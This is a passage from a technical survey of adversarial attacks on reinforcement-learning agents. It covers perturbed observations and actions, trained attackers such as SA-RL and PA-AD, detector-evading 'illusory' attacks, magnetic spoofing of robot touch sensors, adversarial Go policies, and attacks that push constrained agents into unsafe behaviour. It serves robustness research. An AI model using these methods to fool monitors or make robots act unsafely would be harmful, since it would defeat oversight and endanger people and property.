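| Main road | Car park | Turn | 3 | Car park |
| Car park | Car park | Turn | 0 | Main road |
| Car park | Main road | Straight | 0 | Car park |

We find the best attack by starting with a value of 0 for both states and applying the formula for V repeatedly. In each minimum below, the first number is for a true report and the second for a false one.

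| Round | Value on the main road | Value in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(2, 3) = 2 | min(0, 0) = 0 |
| 2 | min(2 + 0.9 × 2, 3 + 0) = 3 | min(0.9 × 2, 0) = 0 |
| 3 | min(2 + 0.9 × 3, 3 + 0) = 3 | min(0.9 × 3, 0) = 0 |

The values stop changing after the second round. The best attack is to lie in both states, which sends the car into the car park and keeps it at the barrier for good. Its return from the main road falls from 20 to 3. An attacker who compared only immediate rewards would do no harm, because they would report the truth on the main road, where the truth gives the car a reward of 2 and the lie gives it 3.

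Realistic tasks have far too many states for such a table, so Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the attacker with PPO, the algorithm they also used to train the victims. Training doesn't guarantee the optimal attack, so the damage this attacker does is a lower limit on what the best attacker could do.

The argument also assumes that the victim responds only to its current observation. If the victim has a memory, its next action also depends on what it saw and did before. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the attacker's state must then include that history. The attacker's problem is still an MDP, but its state space is much larger.

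### When one route can imitate another

An attacker who can replace every action of a fixed victim can reproduce any attack on its observations. A false observation works by changing the victim's action, and the attacker can issue that changed action directly. An attacker who controls only the observations can't always reproduce an attack on the actions, as the window-closing arm showed.

This ranking can change with the attacker's budget. For example, a policy might steer 30° left, the most the wheels allow, if it reads a gap of less than 2 metres, and 30° right otherwise. When the true gap is 2.01 metres, lowering the reading by 2 centimetres turns the wheels by 60°. An attacker who adds noise to the action with α = 0.1 can only move them from 30° right to 24° right.

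Changes to an agent's actions can also be modelled as changes to the dynamics. Tessler and colleagues proved that the takeover model, in which the attacker's action is executed with probability α, is a special case of the robust MDP, because the takeover is equivalent to changing the transition probabilities and rewards. But changing the dynamics can have effects that no action could. In one simulation by Pinto and colleagues, the victim can only push a cart along a line, while the attacker can push the pendulum on top of it in two dimensions.

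Forces can also imitate changes in physical parameters, and Pinto and colleagues use this to justify training against forces alone. Suppose an engine pushes a 1,000 kg car with 2,000 newtons, so the car accelerates at 2 m/s². With 250 kg of extra load it accelerates at 1.6 m/s², as if it had no load and something pushed back with 400 newtons. The added-noise model gives the same result with α = 0.2 and ā = 0, because 0.8 × 2,000 is 1,600. An attacker who can choose a new force at every step can therefore imitate the load, and can also do much more harm than one who can only choose the load once, before the car sets off. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes earlier reports that training against forces also helps with changed parameters, and tests its own controllers on both.

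Li and colleagues go further and treat model errors, sensor noise and environmental perturbations all as external disturbances. This is reasonable for a fixed victim, because a strong enough disturbance can move the world to wherever a false reading would have led it. But the difference matters when designing a better policy, because a victim that is pushed observes where it has ended up and can correct its course, while a false reading gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

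Zhang and colleagues show that finding the best policy against a known attacker who pushes the agent means solving an ordinary MDP. If the attacker instead falsifies observations, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, which is much harder and generally requires a policy with memory. In a small grid world, their attacker repeatedly made a memoryless policy run into a trap, but a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the effect of the same attack.

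### How much, how fast and how often

A perturbation budget needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. FGSM and PGD use the L∞ norm here, which limits the change to each coordinate separately. The L2 norm limits the ordinary length of the whole change, which grows as more coordinates change. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated four-legged robot with 111 coordinates, each coordinate could change by up to 0.15. The L2 length of such a change can reach 1.58, so the same ε allows much larger changes under L∞ than under L2. A budget can also limit how many coordinates the attacker changes. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing robustness, points to attacks that alter only a few features of the observation and still change the agent's decisions substantially.

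*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its budget to raw sensor values, which have different units, so its budgets can't be compared between environments. A budget of 0.1 allows a trivial change to a speed in metres per second, but a change of nearly 6° to an angle in radians.

Small budgets also exclude ordinary changes that are numerically large, such as different lighting in a camera image. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly leaves out such changes, including attacks that use diffusion models to alter images.

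The state-adversarial MDP doesn't limit how fast the false reading may change, because B(s) depends only on the current state. Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s, its sensor reports 50 times a second, and ε is 1 m/s. The attacker may report 21 m/s and then 19 m/s, which would mean braking at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. A simple plausibility check would catch this. If the error could change by at most 0.1 m/s per step, the attacker would need ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, to build up the full error. The attacker's best choice would then depend on the error already introduced, so their state would have to include it.

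Attackers may also have to choose when to attack. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of the world, cites attacks that alter only selected frames and still degrade behaviour over a long horizon. In the car-park example, a single lie on the main road reduces the car's return only from 20 to 19.2, because the car comes straight back. Lying on each of the first ten steps reduces it to about 9.3. An attacker limited to a certain number of lies can plan when to use them by including the number left in their state.

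*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method by Lee and colleagues for attacking an agent's actions. The method spreads its changes over both the coordinates of the action and time, and it reduces reward more than their alternative did.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the victim's internals, while the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues only needs to run the victim many times. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* can't run the victim before the attack. It has only recordings of the task done safely, not necessarily by the victim, and uses them to train a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraint. During the attack, it searches for perturbations that work on the substitute and sends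 the perturbed observations to the victim.

"Black-box" therefore covers very different attackers, and it describes only what they know about the victim. This last attacker still reads the victim's current observation at every step and can alter it before the policy receives it. In most of these models, the attacker knows the true state and the victim doesn't. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* states this advantage explicitly. An attacker might get this much access by breaking into a robot's software, but not by only touching a parcel the robot will pick up.

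### Attacks on physical sensors

*PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could use a tiny magnet to create false touch readings in a robot hand. Many robot hands measure touch with a small magnet embedded in soft rubber. Pressure moves the magnet, and an array of magnetic sensors underneath turns the change in field into a force reading. Manufacturers cancel outside interference by subtracting neighbouring sensors' readings from each other, which works if the interfering field is nearly the same at each sensor. The field of a tiny magnet right next to the array differs from sensor to sensor, so part of it survives the subtraction and looks like force.

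The attacker hides a tag of magnets half a millimetre thick under a barcode or QR-code sticker. They need to know the sensor's model, buy one and measure how it responds to magnets in different places, but they don't need access to the robot. One magnet 3 mm across could add a false force of about 4.2 newtons in the chosen direction and less than 0.7 newtons in the others.

One test of the tags used a robot arm that closes its gripper on a paper box until it measures 1.3 to 2 newtons. Without a tag, all 20 grasps succeeded. A tag that raised the reading made the arm lift the box before gripping it firmly, so the box fell. A tag that lowered the reading made the gripper keep squeezing until it damaged the box. Attacks with the tag that raised the reading succeeded in more than 95% of trials as long as the gripper was within 8 mm of the expected position. In a similar test, a humanoid robot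 pushed over a vase because it detected the contact too late.

Neither robot used reinforcement learning. Both followed fixed paths and compared the force with a threshold, so the experiments show that someone can falsify this observation in practice, but not how a learned policy would respond. The false force was more than twice the gripper's upper threshold, far larger than the small budget the mathematical models typically allow. Also unlike in those models, the attacker can't adjust the tag from step to step after sticking it on.

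Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic interference to attack robots' touch sensors. They raised the measured force more than ninefold and turned its apparent direction by 65°. These changes were enough to disable learned models that classify what the robot is touching.

### Attacks that match what the victim expects

A robot can catch a magnetic tag by comparing its sensors. If the fingertip reports a strong grip while the gripper's motor draws almost no current, one of the two is wrong. More generally, a victim knows how its observations normally follow from its actions, and can raise an alarm when they stop doing so. Franzmeyer and colleagues studied attackers who have to avoid such an alarm. Let ρ be the probability distribution over everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, and ρ_ν the same distribution under attack. The attacker minimises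 the victim's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\log \frac{\rho}{\rho_\nu}\right] \le d$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left measures how easily someone could tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack a perfect illusory attack.

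The car-park example allows such an attack if the car is equally likely to start in either state. The attacker lies at every step, as before. A car that starts on the main road reads "car park", turns, and then reads "main road", as a car leaving the car park would. It is actually at the barrier, where it goes straight for ever and keeps reading "main road". A car that starts in the car park reads "main road" from the beginning. Every sequence of readings is as likely as it would be without an attack, but the average return falls from 19 to 1.5. The attack isn't reward-stealthy, so it would fail against a victim that could see its reward, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't.

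If the car always started on the main road, it would expect to read "main road" at every step, so even one false reading could expose the attack. A perfect illusory attack therefore needs some randomness in the environment, and avoiding detection can limit the damage it does. In an example from *Illusory Attacks*, one of two starting states has probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. An attacker who always misreports the state reduces the victim's return from 1 to 0, but also swaps how often the victim sees each state. To preserve the original frequencies, the attacker has to report the more common state truthfully half the time, which leaves the victim with a return of 1/6.

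For larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks by choosing a false starting observation and then simulating how the victim's actions would play out from there. The victim in effect controls a simulation, while its commands move the real system. They also trained attackers to keep the divergence below a limit. In four simulated control tasks, an automated detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught older attacks almost every time but rarely caught the trained ones. The older attacks did more damage when nobody acted on the alarm. The researchers set the limit to suit the detector's sensitivity in each task, which helped the trained attackers.

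Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They found the older attacks suspicious, but were about as likely to accept a run under an illusory attack as a run with no attack. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

All of these attackers could falsify the victim's whole observation. An attacker with a magnetic tag controls the touch reading but not the motor current, so they can't keep the two consistent.

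## How attacks cut reward

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations still has to find the alteration that reduces the agent's reward the most. Methods from 2017 mostly treated each time step separately. By 2021, researchers were training attackers to plan over a whole episode. On some simulated robots, older attacks could do little more than make the robot stop, while the trained attackers made it run backwards under the same limit on alterations.

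### Displacing the best action

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to agents that play Atari games from screen images. They trained agents for four games with three algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two, TRPO and A3C, train a policy that outputs a probability for each action.

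FGSM needs a quantity J to increase. Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well, so that its favourite action a* is the right one, and used

$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

Raising J makes the agent's top action less likely. A DQN agent always takes its top action, which makes the gradient zero for almost every input, so the attack first converts the agent's Q-values into probabilities. The attack takes one gradient computation per frame and requires access to the victim's network.

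The agents received pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and in many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on this scale, so a change this small is invisible and rounding to 8 bits removes it. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can change the numbers after the camera has encoded the picture. A larger ε removes this limitation. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of PGD with changes of up to one full brightness level. A DQN agent's score in Pong, a table-tennis game, fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and its score in Freeway fell from 34 to 0.

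Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the change on a few pixels, which did more damage than spreading the same total evenly. Their agents read four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 pixel values. Changing each value by 0.001 adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

An attacker without access to the victim's network can train a separate agent on the same game, compute the false images for that agent and show them to the victim. This attack did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games it still reduced the return significantly, even when the two agents were trained with different algorithms.

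The weakness of this objective is that it doesn't account for which action replaces the agent's preferred one. Suppose going straight is worth 10 to a car, changing lanes 9.8 and braking hard 2. An attack that makes the car change lanes succeeds by this measure but reduces its reward by only 0.2.

### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value instead. In the example, the car would brake hard and lose 8. Their attack on a DQN agent has five steps:

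1. Find the worst action a_w in the true state, according to the victim's Q-values.
2. Compute the direction in which a small change to the observation makes a_w more likely.
3. Try several random distances in that direction, all within the budget.
4. For each resulting observation, work out which action the victim would take and look up its Q-value in the true state.
5. Send the victim the observation that leads to the lowest value.

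They also tested a version without gradients, which tries random changes and keeps the most harmful one. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this random search reduced reward more than Huang and colleagues' attack did, and the gradient version reduced it further. The pole-balancing agent reads only four numbers and the car agent only two, so a random search covers most of the possibilities. It would cover far fewer for a camera image.

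Later tests on Atari games favoured the older objective. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, compared the two objectives on DQN agents in seven games. Making the best action less likely did more damage in six of them, and aiming for the worst action did more in one. The older objective may have done better because the perturbation budgets were tiny, and displacing the best action takes a smaller perturbation than replacing it with one particular bad action.

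If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the attacker can lower Q directly by gradient descent. Pattanaik and colleagues gave the critic the false observation as well as the action. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, part of the resulting gradient then measures how bad the false situation would be if it were real, which has no effect on the victim's return. They corrected the update to

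$$\tilde{s}^{\,k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\tilde{s}^{\,k} - \eta \, \nabla_{\tilde{s}^{k}} Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}^{\,k}))\big)$$

where η is the step size and the critic always receives the true state *s*. The corrected attack worked better.

### Choosing when to attack

A wrong move in Pong does little harm while the ball is on the far side of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore limited how often the attacker may interfere, partly because frequent changes are easier to detect. Ideally, the attacker would pick the most damaging set of steps. But an episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets, so Lin and colleagues used a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

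$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker interferes only when c(s), the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities in state s, reaches a threshold β. With β = 0.5, the attacker attacks if the agent's three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, since c is 0.88, but waits if the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, since c is only 0.03.

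At each chosen step, the attacker looks for a small change to the agent's input that makes it prefer the action it originally preferred least. Schott and colleagues distinguish between methods that find the smallest change that alters a network's output and methods that find the most effective change within a fixed budget. Lin and colleagues used a method of the first kind, developed by Carlini and Wagner, and stopped the search once the change to every pixel was below 0.007.

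An attacker can choose to attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps this way reduced reward as much as attacking all of them. The method relies on the agent having strong preferences when its choice matters. A poorly trained agent may have no preference between two actions even when one of them loses the game, and the attacker would then miss the opportunity.

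Lin and colleagues also built the enchanting attack, which lures the agent into a state the attacker has chosen. They describe it as the first attack on such agents that plans ahead. The attacker first trains a network on recorded play to predict future frames from the current one and a list of actions. An attack that should reach its target in H steps then works as follows:

1. Generate 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predict where each one leads.
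2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, generate new sequences that resemble them, and repeat.
3. Alter the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Plan again from the state that actually results.

In three of the five games, the attack reached the target state more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets came from playing random actions, so the test measured control over the agent rather than lost reward. An attacker who wanted to cut reward would also need to know which states are bad for the agent.

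### Attacks that do without the victim's critic

Most later work on reward attacks uses simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents read the positions and velocities of the robot's body and control its motors, and in the walking tasks they earn reward mainly for moving forward. Many learn with PPO, whose critic usually estimates the value of a state, V(s), but not the value of an action. An attacker who searches for a false observation with a low V will find one that describes a bad situation, but showing it to the agent won't necessarily make the agent act badly in its real situation.

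Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks in 2020 that don't use the victim's critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the permitted observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most, as measured by the KL divergence. The policies they attacked choose actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Σ, so this amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \; \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big)$$

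At the true observation, the action difference that MAD maximizes and its gradient are both zero, so plain gradient ascent would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the steps. The attack needs only the policy network, but it doesn't account for the consequences of the changed actions. A large change of action may be harmless, which also makes MAD unreliable for raising the cost of a constrained agent.

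The Robust Sarsa attack gives the attacker a critic of their own. The name comes from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the victim without interfering, records these five items at every step, and trains a network Q to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

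The first sum makes the estimates consistent over time. For example, if a step earns 2, the next action has an estimated value of 100 and γ is 0.99, the value of the current action should be 101. If the network outputs 98, the error is 3. The second sum penalises sudden jumps in Q between an action and the nearby actions in B(a). Without this penalty, the critic may have steep slopes that don't correspond to a real loss of reward, and the attack would follow them. Once the network is trained, the attacker uses it in the corrected critic attack.

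Zhang and colleagues tested these attacks on a one-legged robot (Hopper), a two-legged one (Walker2d) and a humanoid, all trained with PPO. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. The critic column gives the return under the attack that lowers V.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
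| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, MAD cut the return no more than random noise did, while Robust Sarsa cut it by 80%. Testing this agent only with noise, the critic-based attack and MAD would have made it look robust.

### Why a good critic is still short-sighted

Robust Sarsa uses Q to estimate the whole future return, not just the immediate reward. But the attacker learns Q by watching the victim act without interference. Q therefore estimates the return after one bad action on the assumption that the victim acts on true observations from then on. In an actual attack, the attacker keeps interfering.

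Sometimes this makes no difference. In the car-park example, the Q-values on the main road are 19.2 for turning off and 20 for going straight. In the car park, they are 16.2 for going straight and 18 for turning. An attacker who always induces the action with the lower Q-value will lie in both states, and lying in both is the best possible attack.

In other cases, the attacker does worse by relying on Q. Suppose a car approaches a junction where its normal route earns 20, and the attacker can make it take either of two wrong turns. One leads to a detour that earns 12 whatever happens next. The other leads to a cliff road that earns 18 if the car reads the road correctly, but 2 if another false reading makes it drive off the edge. The Q-values of the two turns are 12 and 18, so an attacker who relies on Q chooses the detour. An attacker who plans a second false reading chooses the cliff road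 and cuts the car's reward to 2.

### Training the attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker to plan in this way. Later papers call the method SA-RL. It repeats five steps:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state *s* and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips *s* + Δ to the budget and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state.
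4. The program records −*r* as the attacker's reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

Besides running the victim many times, the attacker has to read the true state and the victim's reward at every step.

SA-RL has to learn a false value for every coordinate of the observation, which means thousands of values per step for an agent that reads camera images. PA-AD, a method from Sun and colleagues, makes the problem smaller by splitting the attacker in two. A network called the director learns which way to push the victim's behaviour, and a procedure called the actor then searches for an observation that pushes it that way.

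In an Atari game the director simply names an action â. The actor looks for the permitted image that gives â the largest lead over every other action:

$$\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \Big( \pi(\hat{a} \mid \tilde{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \Big)$$

For a robot, the director outputs a motor command, and the actor searches for the observation that makes the victim's command closest to it. If the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one strongest attack always goes as far as it can in its chosen direction, so the director can ignore smaller shifts without weakening the attack.

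In PA-AD, only the director needs reinforcement learning, and in an Atari game it chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all possible images. The actor uses gradients through the victim's network, so PA-AD is a white-box attack, while SA-RL is black-box.

Sun and colleagues tested both on the same four MuJoCo victim agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2021. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot and Ant is a four-legged one. The budget ε applies to each coordinate after scaling.

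| Task | Coordinates | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

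The two trained attackers, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, did the most damage in every task. Zhang and colleagues' pictures of HalfCheetah and Ant show that Robust Sarsa made the robots stop moving, which leaves a small positive return. SA-RL made them run in the wrong direction, which makes the return negative. To run backwards, a robot has to keep its balance and coordinate its legs over many steps, so this plausibly takes an attacker that plans.

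PA-AD was much stronger than SA-RL on Ant, whose observation has the most coordinates, and somewhat weaker on HalfCheetah. The results also depend on the individual victim. MAD reduced the return of this Walker2d agent by 36% but that of the 2020 agent by only 3%, although both agents had learned with PPO and the attack budget was the same.

The two methods differed more on Atari games. These are Sun and colleagues' average scores for DQN agents:

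| Game | ε | No attack | Make best action less likely | Aim for worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |

SA-RL had almost no effect in Pong, although in theory it should find the strongest attack. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD but didn't find a good attack in that time. The one-step attacks, which need no training, did far better. The perturbation budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so this result also requires an attacker who alters the image after encoding.

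Sun and colleagues also attacked Ant agents that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks. Two of these agents earned returns of 2,511 and 3,765 under the SA-RL attack, but −1,296 and 220 under PA-AD with the same attack budget.

### Spending a limited budget on the motors

An attacker who alters motor commands also has to decide how much to plan. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of using an attack budget, which might represent the energy needed to interfere with a motor.

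The myopic attack can change the victim's command by at most *b* at each step. It computes the gradient of the victim's expected reward with respect to each joint's command, moves the command in the direction that lowers the reward, and shrinks the change if it exceeds *b*. When *b* limits the Euclidean length of the change, each joint's command changes in proportion to its gradient. For example, if two joints have gradients of 4 and 3 and the change is shrunk to a length of 1, their commands decrease by 0.8 and 0.6.

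The look-ahead attack has a single budget B for a window of H steps. It minimises

$$G + \sum_{k=1}^{H} r(s_k, a_k + \delta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_H)\| \le B$$

where δ_k is the change to the command at the *k*-th step of the window, and G is the reward the victim earns after the window, when the attacker leaves its commands alone. In practice it works as follows:

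1. Simulate the rest of the window with a copy of the victim and its environment.
2. Compute the most harmful change at each simulated step, ignoring the budget.
3. Reduce the sizes of these changes until together they fit within B.
4. Apply the first change to the real command.
5. Subtract its size from B, shorten the window by one step, and start again.

Suppose the window has three steps, the unlimited changes have sizes 3, 2 and 0.5, and the sizes may add up to at most 3. The closest allowed sizes are 2, 1 and 0, so the attacker makes the largest change at the first step and none at the last. A myopic attacker with the same total would be limited to 1 at every step. Lee and colleagues found that the look-ahead attack reduced reward significantly more than the myopic attack when both had the same total budget.

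The attacker needs the victim's network, access to its commands and a simulator that can reproduce its situation. This look-ahead is more limited than a trained attacker's because, in the published algorithm, the simulated victim carries out its own unaltered commands. The simulation therefore shows where along the normal route a push would do the most damage, but not where a series of pushes would lead. Planning again after each step partly makes up for this.

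Lee and colleagues also had to approximate the reward. For agents without a Q-network, they used the probability that the policy gives to an action, assuming that likely actions are good ones. For these agents, the attack steers the motors away from the preferred command whether or not the alternative is harmful. Huang and colleagues' objective has the same weakness.

### Opponents who win by strange behaviour

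In a two-player game, an attacker can cut the victim's reward by training an opponent to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated contests between robots. The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing. The attacker could observe the victim's actions in an unlimited number of games but could not see inside its network.

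In one contest, the victim is a runner that has to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%, although it fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by physically blocking the runner. They gave the runner a constant, false reading of the blocker's position, so that it couldn't see what the blocker was doing. This raised an ordinary blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning because of how the runner responded to seeing its posture.

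Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims reliably. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in the running contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The attack was weaker in sumo between humanoids, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did.

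Further training against the adversary protected the victim from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically obstructing it.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents remain vulnerable to such opponents even when the observation has few dimensions and shows the full state of the environment. This suggests that the vulnerability doesn't require large observations like those of these humanoids, which receive hundreds of numbers about their own bodies and their opponents'.

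Go provides a stronger test, because the program receives the exact position and searches ahead before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. In what is called the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo's search is stronger with more visits, which are roughly the positions it examines per move. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo with one visit and 973 of 1,000 with 4,096 visits.

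KataGo's developer then included such positions in its training. Against a version from May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games at one visit and none of 400 games at 600 visits. But after further training, the adversary could beat the new version too. It still captured a ring, which it now built in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The developer added more positions from newly discovered attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another adversary that won 56% of its games against the updated KataGo at 65,536 visits by building a larger, oblong ring. More search lowered the adversaries' win rates but didn't remove the weakness.

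### Attacks still in use in 2026

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested new defences against Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, which they call state of the art. They didn't include FGSM or MAD. Three of their MuJoCo tasks, and the budgets, are the same as in the older results, so those results are still useful for comparison. Jiang and colleagues (2026) also used an attacker trained to lower the reward in their work on agents with safety rules.

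Andam and colleagues attacked agents that had all been trained with some protection against false observations, and some still failed badly. The SA-RL attack cut one HalfCheetah agent's return from 5,666 to −89 and one Walker2d agent's from 6,129 to 401.

Their results also show that attacks that plan ahead don't always do the most damage. They tested eight training methods on three tasks, and Robust Sarsa did the most damage to 13 of the 24 resulting agents, though often by a small margin. Attackers trained to plan evidently didn't always learn the stronger attack that planning allows.

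## How altered observations make a constrained agent unsafe

Robust Sarsa searches for the false observation that most lowers a critic's estimate of future reward. An attacker who wants a constrained agent to break its safety rule can run the same search on a critic that estimates future safety cost, but raise the estimate instead. Other attacks don't need such a critic, because they identify dangerous actions using a written safety rule or recordings of safe behaviour alone.

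### Attacks that use the victim's critics

At each step, the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues picks the false observation s̃ that maximises the cost critic's estimate, Q_c(s, π(s̃)). Their maximum-reward attack uses the reward critic Q_r instead. It relies on the fact that an agent that already gets as much reward as its constraint allows can get more only by breaking the constraint. Both attacks search by PGD. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't normally train critics that estimate the value of individual actions, so Liu and colleagues trained these two separately.

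They also adapted MAD, which changes the victim's action as much as possible without regard to danger. Their version interferes only in risky states:

$$\nu_{AMAD}(s) = \begin{cases} \nu_{MAD}(s) & \text{if } V_c(s) \ge \xi \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the experiments, the threshold ξ was set so that the attack acted only in the riskiest 10% of states, on the reasoning that a wrong action does little harm while the agent is far from any boundary.

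The victims had all trained with PPO-Lagrangian, without an adversary, under a cost limit of 5. The Run tasks reward speed but add a cost when the agent exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. The Circle tasks reward running around a circle, but parts of the circle lie outside the area where the agent may go. Each cell of the table gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | MAD in risky states | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
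|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
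| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

Car-Run is the clearest case. In episodes of only 200 steps, both critic-based attacks raised the cost from 0.16 to about 184 and the return from 561 to 625.

The return, which in this task comes mainly from distance covered, rose by 11%. This suggests that the car spent nearly the whole trip slightly over its speed limit rather than far over it. The cost counts only the steps spent over the limit, regardless of how fast the car is going.

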